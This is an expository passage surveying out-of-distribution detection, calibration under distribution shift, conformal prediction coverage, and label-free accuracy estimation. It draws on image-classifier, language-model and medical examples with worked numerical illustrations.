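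A classifier always mislabels an image from a new class, because the right answer isn't among its labels. But it may still recognise a cat photographed in fog. If it does, flagging the photograph discards a correct answer, and if it doesn't, the flag is useful. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) therefore uses separate measures for altered images that a particular model should accept and those it should reject. The same foggy photograph can then count as acceptable for one model and not for another.

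### How often is an alarm right?

The share of foreign inputs affects how useful an alarm is, although it doesn't affect FPR95. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are foreign. The threshold keeps 95% of the ordinary inputs, and FPR95 is 30%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of the 565 alarms, 70 are correct, or about one in eight. Even a detector that caught all 100 foreign inputs would be correct in only about one alarm in six, because the threshold would still flag 5% of ordinary inputs. If only 0.1% of inputs were foreign, about one in 72 of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

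A less sensitive threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more foreign inputs. If the system still caught 70 foreign inputs, it could flag no more than 70 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, or 0.7%, for at least half its alarms to be right. Ma, Zou and Liu's *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes a decision rule that keeps the expected share of alarms that are false below a chosen level. In the earlier example, that share is 88%.

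### Atypical features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues argue that better scores can't solve the underlying problem. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are atypical, and logit-based scores measure whether its label is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data.

In one experiment, a network learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then given photographs of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely, and no calculation on those features could have separated them well.

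To see whether this also happens with larger networks, Li and colleagues ran an "oracle test" on four networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier to tell ImageNet images from foreign images using the networks' features. Unlike an ordinary detector, which is trained without labelled foreign images, the oracle had examples of both kinds. It still made errors on the harder sets of foreign images. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a linear classifier can miss a difference that a more flexible one would find. But the errors do suggest that the features lack some of the information needed to separate the images.

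The oracle test also showed that even when the features contain the information a detector needs, many irrelevant features make it hard to find. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, finding those directions required the foreign images, and the directions that helped with one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

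Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 tests without the memo error. A classifier trained on labelled foreign examples separated them from familiar ones with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors without such examples did worse.

Measuring epistemic uncertainty doesn't avoid these problems. A Bayesian model's uncertainty about its weights shrinks as it receives more familiar data, even though airplanes are still just as different from anything a classifier of cats and dogs was trained on. In a three-class experiment by Li and colleagues, adding training data made OOD detection worse, until the Bayesian model did about as badly as a single ordinary model.

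### Are detectors useful for catching errors?

One reply is that many users don't need to know where an input came from. If a hospital sends every flagged scan to a doctor, the flag is useful whether the scan is unlike the training data or the classifier has misread it. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) therefore treats OOD detection and error prediction as complementary, and proposes measures that cover both.

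This changes how many alarms are useful. Suppose that in the example with 10,000 inputs, the classifier had misread 200 of the 495 ordinary inputs that the detector flagged. Then those 200, along with the 70 foreign inputs it flagged, would make 270 of the 565 alarms useful, or nearly half. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes detectors' difficulty in separating misread familiar images from foreign ones as an overlooked limitation, but this difficulty doesn't harm the hospital because both kinds of alarm are useful to it.

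The best score for one purpose may be poor for the other, though. Capelli and colleagues tested how well several methods identify errors on familiar images. Maximum softmax probability had AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.90 on two networks, matched only by another method based on softmax outputs. A single-layer Mahalanobis detector scored 0.46 and 0.72. (Whether such scores can predict a model's overall accuracy on new data is a separate question.)

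Trying to detect errors instead of foreign inputs does not solve the problem of confident mistakes either. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and found that it classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. A confidence threshold misses these answers whether it is meant to catch errors or foreign inputs.

### Can larger models supply the missing features?

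Another reply is that the features are missing because the training was too narrow. A network trained on very varied images has probably learned what distinguishes cats from dogs, whatever classes an engineer later asks it to recognise. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) supports this with DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled images. Without fine-tuning, DINOv2 detected foreign images better than earlier methods. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four test sets.

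Li and colleagues accept that broad training usually helps, but argue that scale alone isn't enough. They tested twelve models of different sizes, and even the largest, a version of DINOv2 called ViT-G/14, had more than 5% irreducible error in the oracle test on ImageNet-OOD. The best available detector performed well below the oracle. They add that some improvements come from models having already seen the out-of-distribution classes. Models trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn, detected ImageNet-OOD images much better than other models of similar accuracy.

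Fi-ImageNet-1k provides evidence for both sides. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested models that place images and text in a shared space, so that a photograph of a fish lies close to the fish's name. If a(x, t) measures the similarity between image x and label t, the score is

s(x) = Σ a(x, known labels) / [Σ a(x, known labels) + Σ a(x, other labels)]

Suppose a photograph of a Denison barb has a total similarity of 4 to the known labels and 12 to the label "Denison barb". Its score is 4/16, or 0.25, so the detector is likely to flag it. If "Denison barb" isn't among the other labels, the score may be close to 1.

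The table shows how FPR95 depended on the other labels for SigLIP 2, the model with the best results.

| Other labels | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best score using known labels only) | 71.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the known labels | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 similar classes suggested by a language model | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the foreign classes | 6.0% |

The method in the last row isn't usable as a detector, because it requires knowing in advance which foreign classes will appear. But its result shows that the model's features contain most of the information needed, which favours the optimists about scale. The other rows support Li and colleagues' second point, that it is hard to pick out the relevant information without knowing what to look for.

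Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection either. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways. Detection improved with accuracy up to the original network's level, about 76%, and then declined slightly. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xiong et al.) reports that later versions of the models in torchvision, a widely used software library, were more accurate but considerably worse at OOD detection. A detector therefore needs to be tested again after an update.

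### What is out-of-distribution for a language model?

For a large language model, OOD is hard even to define. Users can't compare a prompt with training data that the developer hasn't disclosed, and training data drawn from much of the public internet includes some text on most subjects. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) warns that these models are still limited by their training data and can make confident errors on rare cases or in new settings.

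In practice, researchers define OOD relative to a smaller dataset whose contents they know, such as the fine-tuning data or examples of the prompts a company wants its system to handle. A medical question is then OOD for a bank's chatbot, even if the underlying model was trained on thousands of medical articles.

Li and colleagues tested the first definition on BART, an older language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Logit-based scores had an FPR95 of 95% to 96% on sentence pairs based on image captions, and 83% to 88% on pairs of questions and Wikipedia sentences. The caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so they are more like altered images than new classes. Accepting them is the right decision if BART judges them correctly.

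Studies of how fine-tuning affects detection have reached different conclusions. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that it made detection worse. The survey cites a study of LLaMA, a family of larger models, in which fine-tuning on in-distribution data could improve detection. The models differ, and "foreign" can mean a different task, subject or style, so neither result can be assumed to hold for a new system without a test.

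*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for harmful prompts that is built from a chosen collection of about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. Three embedding models turn each prompt into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The detector then measures where a new prompt lies relative to its neighbours, for example whether it is as close to some harmless prompt as that prompt's own nearest neighbours are. It flags the new prompt if these measurements are unusual.

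Ganguly and colleagues reverse the usual FPR95 by setting the threshold to catch 95% of harmful prompts and reporting the share of harmless ones flagged by mistake. On two collections of offensive tweets, that share was 2.0% and 3.5% for their method, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for the best competing method. At a rate of 2.0%, if 100 of 10,000 prompts were harmful, the detector would flag 95 of them and 198 harmless ones, so about a third of its flags would be correct.

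These figures may overstate how well the detector recognises harm. The harmless examples are instructions and questions for an assistant, so the detector could do well partly by distinguishing tweets from instructions. A separate test on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful, partly addresses this concern. There, the method reduced mistaken refusals by 75% compared with traditional methods. But a harmful request worded like an ordinary instruction could still look typical to the detector.

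Because the score comes from separate embedding models, it stays the same when a company replaces its language model. For the same reason, it can't indicate whether the language model knows the answer. A question about an obscure person's birthday could look typical even if the language model can only guess the date.

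## Do calibration and coverage hold when the inputs shift?

Recalibration and split conformal prediction both fit a number to labelled cases and apply it to new ones. If the new cases come from a different source, neither method corrects for the difference. Researchers have measured the resulting loss of calibration and coverage mostly on image classifiers, and newer networks have given different results from older ones.

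### Image classifiers in 2019 and 2021

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty estimates on shifted inputs. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on copies of the test images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. They also trained a model to predict clicks on online ads, and simulated a shift by replacing some of its input values with random ones.

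The table gives the ECE over all the shifted versions of each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | Ad clicks: median | Ad clicks: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout at test time | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
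| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked well on mild distortions and much less well on strong ones. Its single parameter, T, is fitted on familiar images and then stays fixed. If blur lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 60% but its average confidence only from 90% to 80%, the model becomes overconfident by 20 points, and a fixed T can't correct for that. An ensemble can partly correct for it, because networks that agree on clear images often disagree on distorted ones, and averaging their predictions then lowers the top probability. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ensembling.

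The advertising data are an exception. Calibration was worse with temperature scaling than without it, and the ensemble's ECE was no better than a single network's, although its Brier score was the best for most strengths of shift.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found that some newer designs, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Their calibration also worsened more slowly as distortions grew stronger. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on heavily distorted ones.

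In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared different methods applied to the same kind of network and found that good calibration on familiar images usually doesn't predict good calibration on shifted ones. Minderer and colleagues compared different networks in 2021 and found that those best calibrated on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on several other collections. A team could therefore use results on familiar images to choose a network, but could be misled if it used them to choose a recalibration method.

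Minderer and colleagues also asked whether better calibration is worth a loss of accuracy. They compared two networks in selective prediction, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty for mistakes and referrals unless the system referred more than 70% of cases.

### Two errors that cancel

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three newer image classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, alongside three older ones. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038).

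When the researchers distorted the photographs, the older networks' ECE rose, as in earlier studies, but the newer networks' ECE fell. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure. The newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, and the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

A falling ECE sounds like good news, but here it comes from two errors that offset each other. The networks start out underconfident, and a shift lowers their accuracy more than their confidence. The following invented figures show the effect:

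| Images | Accuracy | Original confidence | Confidence after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 86% | 77% | 86% |
| Distorted | 70% | 69% | 78% |

The gap between original confidence and accuracy shrinks from nine points to one, although the model now makes more than twice as many mistakes. Its confidence scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones any better than before. The small gap also depends on the size of the shift. If accuracy fell to 55% and confidence only to 62%, the model would be overconfident by seven points.

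The last column shows why recalibration can backfire. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence on familiar images, so nothing is left to offset the effect of the distortion. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two strongest levels of distortion. Recalibration helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2, but not on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because an older network had misclassified them.

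Engineers still have reason to correct the underconfidence of these networks. An underconfident model is certain to send too many familiar cases to a person, while its underconfidence helps only if the inputs shift by about the right amount. Even after recalibration, the newer networks had a lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift.

The results were different on medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned two newer and two older networks on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. The convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt), which scan an image with small filters, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets. Recalibration helped about as much on the skin photographs as on ImageNet, but less on the other three datasets. When they distorted the skin photographs, ECE rose along with the error rate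 for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT.

ConvNeXt and BEiT had the same basic designs in both sets of tests, so design alone can't explain why their ECE fell on distorted ImageNet photographs. Hekler and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to training on huge collections of similar photographs, but they did not test this by varying the training. A network that is well calibrated on distorted ImageNet photographs may not be well calibrated on a hospital's scans.

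### Scanners, hospitals and wildlife cameras

Real shifts are more varied than the artificial blur and noise that are convenient for experiments. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts. The data included mammograms from different scanners, tissue samples from laboratories with different staining methods, and wildlife camera photographs of animals in new places.

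Models fine-tuned from large, general-purpose pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images and with every recalibration method. A further test indicated that the pretraining, not the networks' larger size, was responsible. Minderer and colleagues had found that increasing the pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images had no consistent effect on calibration. These findings are compatible because the first concerns whether a model had any broad pretraining, and the second concerns how much it had.

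For single models, adding some unrelated images to the calibration set improved calibration under shift the most. Roschewitz and colleagues used close-up photographs of textures for all eight tasks, including the medical ones, and added about one for every ten ordinary calibration images. Plain temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

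A simplified example suggests why this works. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 calibration images, and engineers add 100 texture photographs and count every answer on them as wrong. Accuracy on the mixture is 900/1,100, or 82%. If the model is about equally confident on both kinds of image, a correction fitted to the mixture will lower its average confidence to around 82%. The model is then about eight points underconfident on familiar images, so its accuracy can fall somewhat before it becomes overconfident.

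As in this example, better calibration on shifted images often came with worse calibration on familiar ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common shifted inputs are. If a correction raised the ECE on familiar images from 0.02 to 0.06 and lowered it on shifted images from 0.20 to 0.12, the average ECE would improve only if more than a third of the inputs were shifted.

Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever correction the researchers used. On shifted images, recalibrating each member before averaging worked better than recalibrating the average, but on familiar images it worked worse. This is probably because the top probability of an average can't exceed the average of the members' top probabilities, and is lower whenever the members disagree about the answer. An ensemble of well-calibrated members therefore tends to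 be somewhat underconfident on familiar images. Adding texture photographs often made ensembles worse, perhaps because the ensembles were already underconfident.

Satellite images are a counterexample to the benefits of pretraining and ensembles. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) took 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, and trained a small classifier on the output of each without changing the encoder. They then simulated clouds and other disturbances. All the encoders lost accuracy, and those pretrained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. On two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, the average ECE rose from 0.023 on clear images to 0.44 under heavy cloud for the satellite group, and from 0.024 to 0.25 for the photograph group.

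The features from the satellite encoders changed less when clouds appeared, but they lost just as much of the information needed for the task. When features still look normal, nothing in them lowers the classifier's confidence. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles solved the problem. The ensembles may have failed because the encoder stayed fixed, so their members' predictions could not differ over information the encoder had already lost. A Gaussian process, which is a more flexible probabilistic classifier, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

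Overconfidence this large also defeats selective prediction. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models' confidence stayed high enough that the system still answered nearly every case. Lehmann and colleagues also found that the ranking of encoders on clear images was a poor guide to their ranking under heavy disturbance, whereas Minderer and colleagues had reported stable rankings for photographs.

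### How a shift breaks the coverage guarantee

The coverage guarantee of split conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, which makes a new case's score equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. A shift can make high ranks more likely.

Suppose 80% of a hospital's calibration scans come from a new scanner and 20% from an old one. With the fitted threshold, the prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of scans from the new machine and 70% of scans from the old one. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, or 90%. If the system moves to a clinic where half the scans come from each type of machine, overall coverage falls to 82.5%, even though coverage for each type is unchanged.

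Coverage can fall much further. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five simple classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in India, and set conformal thresholds for 90% coverage. Coverage was between 80% and 98% on held-out patients from the same dataset, but between 21% and 25% on a second cohort from a hospital in Boston.

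The second cohort was a small demonstration dataset of 97 patients, released for workshops and software testing. Eniolade describes the comparison as a stress test, not a formal validation. The two groups differed in several ways. The disease was present in 62.5% of the Indian patients and 23.7% of the Boston patients, whose disease status came from a formula based on a blood test. Seven of the 24 input features were missing from the Boston data and were filled in for every patient with typical values from the Indian data. The classifiers' AUROC fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58, close to guessing.

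Logistic regression returned a single label for each patient in Boston and was right for 23 of the 97, exactly the number who had the disease, so it probably labelled everyone as ill. A collapse like this is unlikely at an average hospital whose patient mix changes gradually. But the study shows that the 90% guarantee can't be relied on when the data from a new hospital don't match the data used for calibration.

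One of the five classifiers, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, showed a warning sign that could be detected without true labels. Its prediction sets were empty for about 3% of patients in the Indian test set and 53% in Boston. Logistic regression showed no such sign, because each of its prediction sets contained exactly one label.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If only the mix of inputs has changed, calibration can be repaired by giving more weight to the cases that resemble the new inputs. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced this method, called weighted conformal prediction. Each calibration input x gets the weight

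w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how much more common that input is now than it was in the calibration data. Writing sᵢ for the score of calibration case i, the threshold for a new input x is the smallest q for which

Σ w(xᵢ) over cases with sᵢ ≤ q  ≥  (1 − α) · [Σ w(xᵢ) over all cases + w(x)]

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule. In the two-scanner example, scans from the new machine have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and scans from the old machine have a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each old-machine scan therefore counts four times as much as a new-machine scan, and the threshold rises until the weighted coverage is 90%.

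Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by resampling the test cases with known probabilities, so they knew the true weights. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction had an average coverage of 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

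Coverage varied more from one random split of the data to another, because unequal weights leave fewer cases that really count. A common estimate of the effective number of cases is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

With 80 scans of weight 0.625 and 20 of weight 2.5, this is 100²/156.25, so 100 calibration scans are worth about 64.

The method requires that the relation between inputs and labels stay the same and that the weights be known or estimated well. Estimating them requires many new inputs but no new labels. One approach is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a 0.8 probability of being new, that input's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Such estimates become unreliable when inputs have many features.

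Weighting also can't supply information about inputs unlike anything in the calibration set. If the new input's own weight is more than 10% of the total, no threshold satisfies the condition for 90% coverage, so the prediction set has to contain every label. That set meets the guarantee but is useless to a doctor.

When the share of each label changes, the weights must depend on the label, a method Angelopoulos and colleagues credit to Podkopaev and Ramdas. If half the calibration patients were ill and a tenth of new patients are, ill patients get a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and healthy patients get 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The hospital must know or estimate the new share of ill patients, and the disease must look the same in the data as before. The Boston cohort would not have met the second requirement, because seven features no longer carried any information about the patients.

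Estimated weights can do harm even when the data haven't shifted. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the method of Tibshirani and colleagues then has no coverage guarantee, because errors in the weights distort a threshold that would otherwise be correct. The paper's alternative uses weights fixed in advance, such as larger weights for more recent cases. It keeps its guarantee if the data are exchangeable, but it isn't tailored to any particular shift.

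Even without weights, a small shift can lower coverage only slightly. If no event's probability differs by more than five percentage points between the old and new data, coverage can't fall by more than five points, because "the set contains the right answer" is itself an event. But a hospital rarely knows how large that difference is.

### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

If the correct labels arrive soon after the predictions, a system can adjust its threshold without knowing how the inputs have shifted. Gibbs and Candès proposed such a method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, write its update rule as

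qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η · (missₜ − α)

where qₜ is the threshold for case t, missₜ is 1 if the prediction set left out the correct answer and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a 90% target, α is 0.1. If η is 0.05, every miss raises the threshold by 0.045, making later sets larger, and every success lowers it by 0.005. The adjustments balance when there is one miss for every nine successes.

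A short calculation shows why the average coverage approaches the target. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

average miss rate − α = (final threshold − first threshold) / (η · T)

If scores always lie between 0 and 1, a threshold above 1 can't produce a miss, so it must fall, and a threshold below 0 always produces one, so it must rise. This keeps the threshold within a range of width 1 + η. After 1,000 cases with η at 0.05, the average miss rate is at most 1.05/50, or 2.1 percentage points, from the target. The calculation assumes nothing else about the data, so it holds under any kind of shift.

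But coverage can be correct on average over the long run even when a system performs poorly. A system that ignores its inputs can reach 90% coverage by returning the full set of labels nine times in ten. Coverage could also be far too low for a month after a sudden change, then too high for several months. A large η lets the threshold adjust quickly to a change, but also makes it jump around when nothing has changed.

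Liang and colleagues therefore judge methods by adding up the gaps between coverage and the target at each step. Their method checks for signs that the scores have changed and, when it finds them, updates the set of cases used for calibration. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor, for both sudden and gradual changes. The proof assumes that cases are independent, an assumption that the rule of Gibbs and Candès does not require.

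Both methods need the correct answer after each prediction. That is realistic for a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, but much less so for a diagnosis confirmed months later, because the threshold would lag by months. If doctors check only the cases that the system refers to them, the updates would also come from unusually difficult cases, and the threshold would not be right for the others.

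### Language models trained to predict their own accuracy

For a language model, a shift can be as simple as a change of subject. Training a model to give better confidence estimates on questions about chemistry may not improve its estimates on questions about law. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what such training teaches a model.

Researchers trained ten language models with publicly available weights to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to answer it correctly. The training added a small number of adjustable weights to each model and a probe that turned its internal state into a number between 0 and 1. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories left out of training.

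Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy was 0.73. The researchers also switched from verbal answers to a probe, which could explain part of the difference.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with two properties of each model's answers. Accuracy was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. Consistency was

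1 − entropy of the option probabilities / log(number of options)

which is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it always picks the same option. The two can be very different. If a model gives one wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, its accuracy on that question is only 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

On arithmetic, where the test categories were close to the training categories, confidence followed accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the test topics were further from the training topics, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, although its actual accuracy was lower on many questions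 because it kept choosing the same wrong answer.

The pattern held when the researchers tested models on entirely different subjects. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed their accuracy on arithmetic questions and their consistency on science and medicine questions. Across the data as a whole, the less a question resembled the nearest training questions, the closer the model's confidence was to its consistency. The correlation was 0.49, so distance from the training questions explained only about a quarter of the variation between questions.

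One interpretation is that a model learns two things from this training. The first is to detect how concentrated its own answer probabilities are, which it can do for any question. The second is how well it performs on particular kinds of question, which is useful only near the training data. The models learned the first before the second.

This makes the trained confidence useful on new subjects, but like semantic entropy, it misses errors that the model repeats. Calibration can also fail when equally consistent answers are less accurate in one subject than in another. Suppose a model's highly consistent answers are right 90% of the time in chemistry and 60% of the time in law. A confidence score based on consistency and calibrated on chemistry would be about 0.9 in both subjects, which is 30 percentage points too high in law.

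The experiment tested only fairly small models that were compressed to save memory and answered without step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might detect more of their consistent errors, and step-by-step reasoning might expose some of them. A company that trains its model's confidence on one set of subjects should still measure that confidence separately on any other subject it intends to cover, including how often the model is wrong when its answers are most consistent.

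## Can accuracy on new, unlabelled inputs be predicted from these measures?

A hospital can compute a model's confidence on every scan today, but it may wait months to learn which diagnoses were right. If confidence, disagreement or OOD scores could substitute for the missing labels, the hospital would notice a fall in accuracy at once. Researchers have tried to use these scores to estimate accuracy over a batch of new inputs and to find the individual inputs that a model gets wrong.

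### Average confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the new inputs. If that average is 0.83 over 1,000 scans, the model should be right on about 830 of them. This holds if the model is calibrated on the new inputs, or if its overconfidence on some cancels its underconfidence on others.

Calibration often gets worse when inputs shift, and any resulting overconfidence makes an accuracy estimate based on average confidence too high by the same amount. A variant called difference of confidence starts from the accuracy on familiar labelled data and subtracts the fall in average confidence from that data to the new inputs. This corrects for a constant gap between confidence and accuracy, but not for a gap that grows with the shift.

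A model's average confidence can be a poor estimate of its accuracy on new data, even if the model is well calibrated on familiar data and the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Suppose a model gives every scan a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 90% of scans from a new machine and 70% from an old one. It is perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of the two. If all the scans then come from the old machine, average confidence stays at 0.8 while accuracy falls to 70%.

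### Counting cases above a threshold

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaced the average with a count. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on familiar labelled cases that it wasn't trained on.
2. Find the threshold for which the share of those cases above it equals that accuracy.
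3. Estimate the accuracy on new inputs as the share of them above the same threshold.

Suppose the model is right on eight of ten familiar cases. A threshold of 0.75 then works for the confidences below, because eight of them exceed it.

| Inputs | Confidences | Average | Share above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.76, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.82 | 80% |
| New | 0.98, 0.94, 0.88, 0.81, 0.76, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52, 0.45 | 0.73 | 50% |

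Average confidence predicts 73% accuracy on the new inputs, difference of confidence predicts 71%, and ATC predicts 50%. ATC's estimate falls further here because a small drop in confidence pushes several cases below the threshold. ATC assumes only that the number of cases above the threshold stays equal to the number the model gets right, even if they are not the same cases.

The next table gives the average errors in predicted accuracy, in percentage points, for a convolutional network that Garg and colleagues first recalibrated with temperature scaling. This version of ATC uses entropy instead of the top probability. The disagreement method trains two copies of the network from different random starts and uses the share of inputs on which they disagree as its estimate of the error rate.

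| New inputs | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Living-17, same kinds of animal | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

In the last row, the classes stay the same but their members change, as when a network that learned "bear" from some species is tested on others. ATC was still the best of the three, but an error of 11 points is too large for most decisions about whether to keep using a model.

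Garg and colleagues prove that ATC predicts accuracy exactly in a simplified setting where a classifier relies partly on a misleading cue, such as the background, and only the link between that cue and the label changes. If the useful feature also covers a narrower range than before, ATC overestimates accuracy.

### How often models agree

In the same year, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use many models at once. Miller and colleagues had already shown that, for many shifts, a network's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on shifted data almost perfectly. Plotted on a suitable scale, hundreds of networks lie on one straight line:

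Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Finding a and b this way requires labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues found that the share of inputs on which two networks agree follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement needs no labels. An engineer can therefore fit the line to the agreement between pairs of networks, then use it to predict accuracy on the new data from accuracy on familiar data.

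For CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs collected to imitate CIFAR-10, the agreement line had slope a = 0.857 and intercept b = −0.205. For a network with 90% accuracy on familiar images, which is 1.28 on the probit scale, the line predicts 0.857 × 1.28 − 0.205 = 0.89, or 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to true accuracies predicts 80.6%.

A refined version of the method had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points on eight datasets where the linear relationship held. Its errors were larger on tissue samples from new hospitals (5.5 points) and wildlife photographs from new cameras (5.0), although ATC was off by about 12 points on both. The agreement between networks did not form a clear line on either dataset, so an engineer could have seen without labels that the estimates were doubtful, which few other methods make possible.

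The method needs at least three networks, but they can be copies saved at different stages of one training run. With such copies, the predicted accuracy was off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on new ImageNet photographs. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, the agreement line and the accuracy line did not match.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the method to large pretrained models after fine-tuning. On question answering, models fine-tuned from different base language models all lay on one line. On distorted ImageNet photographs, the method had a small advantage over ATC. Its average error was 15.0% of the true accuracy (9 points if the true accuracy is 60%), compared with 15.9% for ATC and 22.8% for average confidence. These figures exclude the distortions for which agreement did not form a good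 line.

### Image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

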